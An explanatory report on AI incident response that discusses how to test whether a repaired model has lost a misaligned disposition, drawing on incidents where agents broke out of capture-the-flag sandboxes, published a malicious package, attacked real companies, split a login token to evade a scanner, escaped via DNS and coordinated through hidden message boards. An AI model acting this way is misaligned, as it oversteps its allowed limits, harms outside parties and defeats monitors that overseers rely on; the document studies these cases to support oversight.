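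Much of the evidence on changing the policy comes from small models. Wu and Tang studied the rebound in models with 3 and 4 billion weights, and tested their remedy on models with up to 8 billion. *Countdown-Code* also used models with up to 8 billion, the intervention benchmark used a single 4-billion-weight model, and the test of a reopened loophole used one with 14 billion. These models usually made one short attempt at each problem, whereas OpenAI's agents worked for hours and could look for a new loophole when one closed. Studies of larger models have covered how hacking spreads, safety training (Anthropic) and securing the environment (Thaman), but not how quickly hacking returns when a loophole reopens.

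## How to test whether a disposition is gone

A repaired model may behave well for a month only because the conditions that bring out its old behavior haven't occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in the British tests. Every run used the same weights, but someone who saw only the other 34 would have had no reason to worry.

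When the trigger is rare, a period without misconduct is only weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose a responder gives a repair a 50% chance of having worked, the trigger appears in 1 session in 10,000, and an unrepaired model misbehaves in 80% of the sessions that contain it. If the repair failed, the chance of seeing no misconduct in 5,000 sessions is still 67%. By Bayes' rule, 5,000 sessions without misconduct should raise the responder's confidence from 50% to only about 60%. Three sessions with the trigger and no misconduct would raise it from 50% to about 99%.

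After several of its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found only the four incidents it already knew about. But very few of those transcripts can have contained the same conditions. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

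### Replaying an incident from the start or from the middle

In a replay test, a developer recreates the conditions of an incident and counts how often the model repeats the behavior:

1. Rebuild the task, tools, permissions and reasoning budget, with simulated versions of any outside services.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a repeat.
3. Run the old model many times from a clean state. If it rarely misbehaves, the reconstruction is missing something.
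4. Run the repaired model the same number of times and compare the rates.

Full replays are expensive when the misconduct comes late. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one contained almost 1,900 actions. Resampling saves time by starting inside the transcript:

1. Choose a point shortly before the harmful action.
2. Keep everything the model had read and written up to that point, and discard the rest.
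3. Leave this history unchanged for a baseline, or edit one thing in it.
4. Let the model continue for one or more steps while another model invents the results of its commands, so that nothing really runs.
5. Repeat many times and count how often the model takes the harmful action.

In the notation used earlier, resampling estimates π(a | h) for one history h, so it can measure behavior that full replays would almost never reach. If 1 run in 1,000 reaches the chosen point and the model attacks in 2% of resamples from there, the model attacks by that route in about 1 of every 50,000 runs. Resampling from that point gives no information about other routes.

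The history also contains the old model's behavior. A repaired model that continues from it may go along with a plan it would never have started, or it may reject a plan only because the style is unfamiliar. Anthropic warns that some misconduct in its resamples may come from models continuing what was already in the transcript.

### The four incidents that Anthropic studied

Anthropic published its assessment in September 2026. All the incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

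- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to access a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and in one of them it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
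- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into a neighboring system, then stopped when it recognized a real company.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model went on to break into someone else's machine.

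In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. When it showed fresh copies of the model each result from the transcript separately, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated results as real only 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

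#### Editing the evidence

Anthropic then resampled three of the incidents with edited transcripts. It did not resample the Opus 4.6 incident.

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Actions outside the sandbox | Signs of a real server, such as genuine-looking certificates | About 45% | About 45% |
| Opus 4.7 | Any action against the real company | A registration record showing a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
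| Opus 4.7 | Any action against the real company | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Any action against the real company | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | Backing off within ten turns | A fictitious company name in place of the real one | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Backing off within ten turns | An opening line in its reasoning that the target was real | 5.5% | 100% |

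At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the signs of a real server raised the share of resamples in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they did not change its actions. The model stopped using its original route only when Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. In 22% of those resamples, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

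The three models therefore responded to different information. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real and responded when told it had no permission, while the research model responded reliably only when told plainly that the target was real. A responder who based a test on the Opus 4.7 incident and used it on all three models could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other two.

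The research model's 5.5% also shows the risk of relying on one good outcome as evidence of good judgment. In the original transcript, the model stopped after recognizing a real company, but when rerun from the same point, it usually continued.

Reminders about the scope of the task lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of resamples when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. A test that states the rules just before the model has a chance to break them will make it look safer than it would be hours into a task.

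#### Asking the model

AISI used a similar method on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary that the model received of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

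Five other models also frequently attacked in conditions where their outputs stated that attacking would harm real people. An interview is therefore a very weak test of a repaired model, because a model can correctly identify what it should do, as Mythos 5 did, and still attack.

### Simulating whole incidents

Anthropic built simulated scenarios that ran from the beginning, so that the tested model did not start from another model's misconduct. One was a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took such an action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

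This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but it is weak evidence that the disposition is gone. The older models Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%) had lower rates than the new models in the same scenario, though Opus 4.8 (39%) had a higher one. Much of the improvement is therefore a recovery from Mythos 5's unusually bad result.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the absolute rates with caution. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to draw out misconduct, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often similar conditions come up in ordinary use. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had already written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. The new models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 and were less likely to cause harm when they did.

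A different scenario imitated parts of OpenAI's July incident, including the message board with notes from other agents. None of Anthropic's production models, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs, which supports the idea that reward hacking can lead to such attacks. A developer who had tested Mythos 5 only on this scenario would have passed it, even though it caused severe harm in 82% of runs on another hacking task.

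### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Its training data contained milder cases of it, such as a model deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. But the rate of these cases did not rise during training, so training did not obviously reward them.

The best evidence about the policy comes from an experiment on training. Some of Anthropic's alignment environments give a model a task with a legitimate obstacle and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic prepared a few of these for Mythos 5 but released a version trained without them, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

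Later, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a broader set of alignment environments. In simulated tests, the original checkpoint had averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The new version averaged 2.8, and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

The two versions came from the same checkpoint, so this is much closer to a controlled comparison of policies than anything from the OpenAI incident. It is not perfectly controlled, because Anthropic had also penalized Mythos 5 for asking unnecessary questions. The score measures how the model reasoned, not how often it caused harm, and a score of 2.8 means some of the problem remains.

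Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently, with an initial term of eight weeks and access to staff and additional transcripts, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was based solely on Anthropic's own risk report. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, and check whether planned fixes would address its causes.

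### Testing the safeguards or testing the policy

OpenAI used replays to decide whether to bring back the long-running model from the speedrun. The model had also failed in another session, where a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program was running.

OpenAI turned such failures into new evaluations. It restored limited access after the retraining and replays described earlier, once it had judged that the misaligned actions its new monitor missed were of low severity.

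In one of those missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

The replays mainly tested the monitor. If the model attempts a harmful action in a fraction a of runs and the monitor misses a fraction m of those attempts, harm gets through in a fraction a × m of runs. A model that attempts harm in 50% of runs under a monitor that misses 2% of attempts has the same 1% harm rate as a model that attempts harm in 1% of runs with no monitor. Without a monitor, the first model would cause harm 50 times as often as the second. OpenAI reports an improvement in m but gives no figures for a.

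A model may behave well in a replay for reasons other than its retraining. OpenAI notes that a model may not repeat a misaligned action every time, because its behavior is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. To isolate the policy, OpenAI could run the old and new weights in a sealed copy of the environment, with the monitor recording attempts but not stopping them. If the monitor paused a session, OpenAI would not see what the model would have tried next.

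OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behavior in real use. This is some evidence that the model's policy changed, though the monitor was also present in real use. Once a developer has trained a model to do well on an evaluation, good results on it are much weaker evidence of such a change. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI warned that turning caught failures into evaluations and then optimizing against them could favor models that behave well only where they expect oversight. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some incidents out of training and using them only in the final test.

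### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each test, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives such a run at least a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest rate not ruled out (95%) | Events at that rate in 20,000 runs |
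| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate after 300 clean tests may well be zero. But those tests cannot rule out 200 events in a deployment as large as the one in the earlier calculation about founders. If one founder is enough to start a message board, even 60,000 clean tests would not rule out a 63% chance of at least one founder. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 1.2 million clean tests.

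If a developer knows that only 1 run in 1,000 reaches the dangerous point, they can resample from that point. If 300 resamples show no misconduct, the rate of misconduct by that route is probably at most about 1 run in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, that the grader notices every failure, and that the tests resemble the model's later work. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI agents.

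Repeating one scenario many times adds less information than testing many scenarios. Anthropic measured biased reasoning with 12 scenarios, each run five times. If a model passed all 60 runs, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 5% on how often the behavior occurs. But if the model's behavior depended entirely on the scenario, the 60 runs would amount to only 12 independent tests, and as many as 22% of similar scenarios could still produce the behavior.

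Graders also miss failures, and if a grader catches only half of them, the bound on the failure rate doubles. An AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Changed conditions are the hardest to correct for. Three hundred clean runs on the simulated Hugging Face would have correctly put Mythos 5's rate below 1% for that scenario, but that figure would not have applied to the capture-the-flag task.

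### When the model recognizes the test

Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of 300 clean tests are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehavior in situations it takes to be real rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognizes every test, clean results give no bound on that rate, however many there are.

Models' awareness of being tested has become a practical problem. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their resampling results because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the outcome. Opus 5.5 had the best score in the group, never attacking in their tests, but that score is one of the hardest to interpret. They think it may be partly because the model's reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

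OpenAI found that during one stage of o3's reinforcement learning, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment environments. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the task as described. In one test of whether the model would record measurements honestly under pressure, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples after later training, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

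A developer therefore can't just discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 treated that belief as permission to misbehave, both in tests and on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model said it was in a simulation. Good behavior should count for much less if the model suspects it is being tested.

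### Looking for a disposition that does not show

Some tests do not need the trigger at all. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a copy of a model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior but let the training change only a small, random part of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behavior should need fewer changes to start showing it everywhere. Their measure is

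R = score after training a small fraction / score after training all of them

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts. A high R means little by itself, so they compare it with R for other models or for unrelated behaviors.

Researchers built five small models that each misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One, for example, left out obvious safety warnings. Ten standard methods for drawing out hidden behavior could not distinguish these models from normal ones, but training 5% of the weights could.

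The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. On ordinary test prompts, the open model Qwen3.6-35B showed no sign of claiming to have run code when it hadn't, but other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that made it do so. With 5% of the add-on weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behavior. R was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviors that the search had not found.

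After an incident, a developer could run this probe on copies of the old model, the repaired model and a similar model that never had the behavior. If the repaired model picks up the behavior almost as easily as the old one, and much more easily than the third, the repair probably left a lot of it in the weights. The result would not reveal the trigger or show that any realistic situation would set the behavior off. The repaired model might retain only a remnant that makes relearning faster, as with the model that had apparently forgotten Korean.

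A negative result means something only if the same probe detects the behavior in the old model. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behavior. All five of their small models, including the one that already had the behavior, struggled to learn one of the behaviors and left tasks unfinished. The best fraction of weights to train also varied between behaviors. Kane and colleagues tested models that still had the behavior, not models that a developer had tried to repair.

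Interpretability tools examine a model's internal activity instead of its weights or its answers. Anthropic used one that turns this activity into short written explanations. Mythos 5's output explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 points in the PyPI transcript. At 44 of those points, the explanations indicated that the environment was real. This suggests that the model's internal activity may have reflected doubts that were missing from its output. But the tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the evidence only weakly suggestive.

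A positive result from such a tool is a good reason to investigate further, especially if it predicts what the model does in a resample. A negative result is harder to use because internal activity exists only while the model is processing something. A model that attacks only when its exercise turns out to be impossible may show nothing unusual while working on a solvable one.

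## What incident response should assume and do

On the first day of an incident, responders have no replays and no repaired model to test. They still have to decide what to shut down, what to delete and which copies of the model can keep running. They need working assumptions to make these decisions, and can drop an assumption once they have evidence against it.

### Assumptions for the first day

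Responders should treat every copy of the weights as suspect. All copies hold the same policy, and one that has behaved well may not have encountered the trigger. This includes idle checkpoints, so responders need a list of where each checkpoint is, which model it came from and who can load it. OpenAI's list was evidently incomplete in July 2026. The company found another checkpoint from the affected family six days after staff had reported the family shut down.

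Responders should expect the behavior to return in another form. After the July rebuild, agents moved their messages from files to directory names, so a search for the old files would have found nothing. It is safer to watch for the behavior's effect, such as a supposedly isolated agent reading what another has written.

If any training took place during the incident, responders should assume that it reinforced the behavior until they have checked which attempts scored well. They should date the incident from when the behavior began, which can be long before anyone noticed it. A checkpoint saved on June 1 would predate the June 27 alert by almost four weeks, but agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May 12. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that two OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that their models began hacking internal systems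 during training, not evaluation.

Models derived from the affected model may share its behavior. A model trained further from the same weights starts with the same behavior, and a model trained only on the affected model's outputs can pick up its tendencies even when the text looks harmless.

Finally, responders should assume that anything the agents left behind is evidence, and copy it before removing it. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own intrusion, and its investigators had come across the same storage account. According to OpenAI, this is how the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. If the responders had deleted the files without copying them, OpenAI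 might have taken longer to learn that its agents had attacked another company.

There can also be legal reasons to preserve materials. According to Gravestein, fifteen attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the attack. But agents must not be able to read the preserved copies, or they may use them, just as agents used the leftover signing key on July 19.

### From the first alert to the locked weights

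OpenAI's main response began with an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine in the cluster and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning.

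The table sorts the main steps by what they affected.

| Date | Step | What it affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 19 | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Running copies and a known trigger |
| July 20 | Shut down six groups of containers, disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts | Artifacts |
| July 20 | Preserved the agents' files on an outside storage account, then removed the public ones | Artifacts |
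| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym completely and cut research containers off from the network and from Artifactory | The agents' surroundings |
| By July 23 | Reported all work with the main model's family shut down, and locked its weights | Use of the policy |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives | Use of the policy, and further changes to it |
| July 29 | Shut down one more checkpoint from the family | Use of the policy |

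(Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it.)

OpenAI dealt with the artifacts within hours but took four days to lock the weights. That order is natural for a security team, because an administrator account is an obvious danger and a file of weights looks like company property. The delay mattered less than it might have because OpenAI had already stopped the exercises that brought out the behavior. These steps kept the model from acting on its learned policy, which is the right aim for the first week, but they did not change the policy.

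OpenAI's lockdown covered one family of models and quarantined the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, stayed on sale with its production safeguards. This difference in treatment may well have been proportionate, but OpenAI gives no test results to justify it. The company also does not say what it did with the weights of the Astra-related model that had used the leftover signing key.

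#### The wider pauses

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes how OpenAI also stopped work on models that had not been involved. Right after the incident, the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately to decide whether it could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment.

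日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes another pause in September. On September 20, an agent in training was working on a search task when it sent questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for about 11 days, until October 1. It looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers of the network.

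As OpenAI describes them, both repairs mostly changed the agents' environment. As agents had done before, the September agent found a route to outside help that its developers had not meant to leave open. It is unknown whether it had the same learned disposition as the July agents. The new blocks would make that route safe either way, but developers could not tell from them whether the next model will look for another.

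### What to do about the policy

After the first week, a developer has five main options for the affected weights.

| Option | What happens to the disposition | Main cost | Main way it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict use | It stays, but cannot act | Loss of the model's work, and of easy access for investigators | Someone overlooks a copy |
| Mask with prompts and safeguards | It stays, and shows less often | Extra computing and some blocked legitimate work | A copy runs without the safeguards, or the agent gets around them |
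| Return to an earlier checkpoint | It goes, if the checkpoint is early enough | All training since that checkpoint | The checkpoint already has the behavior, or the same training teaches it again |
| Retrain with changed rewards | It weakens by an amount that needs measuring | Computing, and time to repair the training tasks | It returns when a loophole reopens |
| Retire the lineage | It goes with the models | The whole investment in the family | The next family learns it from the same tasks or from old outputs |

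A developer can combine them. Restricting use buys time for the others, and any model that returns to work will need some masking.

OpenAI's new monitoring gives some idea of how much computing masking requires. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing. The company estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored. That is a lot at OpenAI's scale, but the company can stop the monitoring at any time, whereas discarding a model is permanent.

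#### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

In the best-known rollback, OpenAI was responding to a product problem rather than a security incident. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which masked some of the flattery, and then restored the previous version. The case was close to ideal for a rollback because the change in behavior had arrived with one update and OpenAI knew from public use how the previous version behaved.

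Rollbacks during training are harder because nobody has used the earlier checkpoints much. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one from February 2026. During reinforcement learning, its Mythos Preview model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior, and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn it again. Without those changes, the behavior would probably have returned after another three days of training.

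Choosing which checkpoint to restore is the difficult part. Suppose a behavior's frequency doubles with each day of training, and a developer notices it at 8%. Three days earlier it was 1%, which a small test could easily miss. The developer would have to go back ten days to get below 1 in 10,000. Real growth won't be this regular, but a developer who goes back only to the last checkpoint that passed a test may restore a weaker version of the same problem.

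OpenAI may not have had a useful checkpoint to go back to. It began the training runs for its new research models, including the main one in the attack, during May and June, and agents were already using the first message board for most of that time. A checkpoint from before the board might have had little or none of the reinforcement learning that made the model valuable. In that case, OpenAI would have lost almost as much by rolling the model back as by retiring it.

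#### Retraining, and the tasks that teach the behavior

Retraining works only if the developer also repairs the tasks and rewards that taught the behavior. In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, after flawed environments began arriving faster than its staff could fix them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training.

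To find out what those flaws could cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside infrastructure, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before this training, the model misbehaved less. This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks matters a lot, though Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of its own incidents.

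A monitor can interfere with retraining. If it ends every attempt it catches, those attempts earn nothing, while a violation it misses can still earn a full reward, so training favors violations the monitor doesn't recognize. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but does not describe the change.

#### When to retire a model

Retirement makes sense when no practical test could show that the model is safe. Zvi argues in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that a developer has to scrap a model and start over if it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on) its tests of sandbox escape. He is right if the sandbagging is established, because further clean results from such a model add little evidence of safety. But a low score alone doesn't establish sandbagging. A developer would also want evidence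 such as much better performance on the same skill in ordinary work.

Responders can retire a model without destroying it. A sealed copy lets investigators run replays and test new detection methods on weights known to have the behavior.

### Deciding on a restart

Stopping a run should require less authority than restarting one. Suppose an alert has probability q of being real, each hour of a real incident does harm H, and each hour of pausing does harm D. Pausing is worthwhile if qH is greater than D. Even if nine alerts in ten are false, pausing is better whenever a real incident would do more than ten times as much harm per hour as the delay. One person on call should therefore be able to stop a run. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board but advised letting the run continue.

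For a restart, q is the chance that the behavior will return, and the people who most want the run to continue are badly placed to estimate it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. After the July incident, OpenAI said it was also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The approver should at least be someone who does not own the run.

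#### What the approver should see

Other dangerous industries use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because new abilities make models harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

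After an incident that may involve a learned behavior, a restart case would need at least:

- a list of every copy, checkpoint and derived model, with its current status
- an explanation of how training could have produced the behavior, and what has changed since
- replays in which the old policy misbehaves and the repaired one does not, with safeguards recording attempts instead of blocking them
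- an attempt by a capable model to break out of the new environment
- a timed test of the procedure for stopping the run
- the events that would stop the run again, written down in advance

The approval should cover one kind of work, not the model in general. OpenAI's restarts after July were specific in this way, limiting the environment, network access and prompts. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments, which is sensible because some of that work produces the evidence needed for later restarts.

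Responders should restart only as many runs as the test evidence supports. If 3,000 clean tests put the likely maximum rate at 1 event in 1,000 runs, a first stage of 100 runs has at most about a 10% chance of an event. Starting 2,000 runs at once would raise that maximum to 86%. A small first stage also lets responders observe the agents in the real environment, where some conditions will differ from the tests.

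#### If the behavior comes back

A recurrence should stop the work automatically and send the decision back to the approver. If the agents could not reach anything from the earlier episode, the recurrence suggests that the policy regenerates the behavior, and the developer should use a stronger remedy than the last one. If a model misbehaves again under a stricter prompt, it needs a rollback or retraining. If it misbehaves again after the developer has repaired the tasks and retrained it, the developer should consider retiring it.

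The people handling a recurrence also need to know about the earlier episode. In July, the leaders of the cleanup did not know that the message board existed, so they could not have recognized its return as a recurrence. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16 with six reports, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. Shared records like these would make a recurrence easier to recognize.

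### How current response plans compare

The table compares NIST's 2025 guidance and the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA with OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for their own models. The federal guidance is written for any organization.

| | US government guidance | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts a response | Signs of an attack, or an agent's uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits | Monitoring alerts and severity triggers, such as unauthorized coordination between agents | A classifier that detects attempts to probe or leave a test environment |
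| First action | Contain the incident, for example by halting a container | Pause after the most severe alerts unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Block the action, end the task and alert a person |
| Learned behavior | Look for root causes, and map the ways an agent could persist | Set thresholds for acting at once, later in the same training run or before the next one | Repair training environments, and roll back training if necessary |
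| Restart | Restore systems from clean copies and return them to normal operation | Approve each kind of work separately | Resume most environments, and hold high-risk ones for manual review or a better classifier |

The government guidance covers systems thoroughly, but its published examples say little about how to repair a model's learned policy. The companies' plans cover both, but neither company has published what evidence it requires before putting a model back into service.

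OpenAI added a misalignment protocol to its AI safety incident plan. The protocol will define which behaviors require escalation and which teams must respond. Its examples include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination across runs, so it would have covered the agents' activity on June 27. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitor with hindsight, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals.

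#### The thirty-minute rule in practice

An incident runs unchecked until responders notice it, decide to stop it and carry out the stop. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, responders are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An incident could therefore run for about an hour even if everyone follows the rule.

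On September 20, the monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, responders missed the deadline by about two hours. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed.

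OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. The control operates where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. Output also stops if the control system fails. The control works very well once someone decides to stop a model, but people still have to make that decision unless a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, in which case the work now stops automatically.

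Anthropic's classifier for evaluations acts before the agent's command runs, so a correct detection can prevent the harm entirely. A false alarm means losing the task, but that risk is worth taking for a test that can run again the next day.

The two companies also presented their pauses differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training environments for its unreleased models for several weeks and had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Anthropic's pauses were narrower than OpenAI's, but both companies had to stop training work to repair it.

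### Would better isolation have been enough?

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. This view has considerable merit. With complete isolation, OpenAI's July agents would have had no shared server for a message board, and Anthropic's models would not have found a misconfigured route to the internet.

OpenAI has partly accepted this point. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) sets out different protections for models in research, staff use and public use. For models in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at that stage.

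But complete isolation is difficult to build and even harder to maintain. The September agent got out through DNS after two months of work on containment. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack its new defenses. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for a company's own testers to find these gaps, but the results give little reason to think they found them all.

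A model also has to leave isolation to be useful. When OpenAI's staff begin using a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its tests, so there was no failure of isolation to fix. In both settings, safety depends more on what the model tends to do. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards will not be enough as models improve, and that developers must fix the training process, though nobody yet knows how.

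It makes sense to isolate the model first, because isolation works immediately and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's learned policy. Isolation alone makes the laboratory safer, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe to use outside it.

### A proportionate rule

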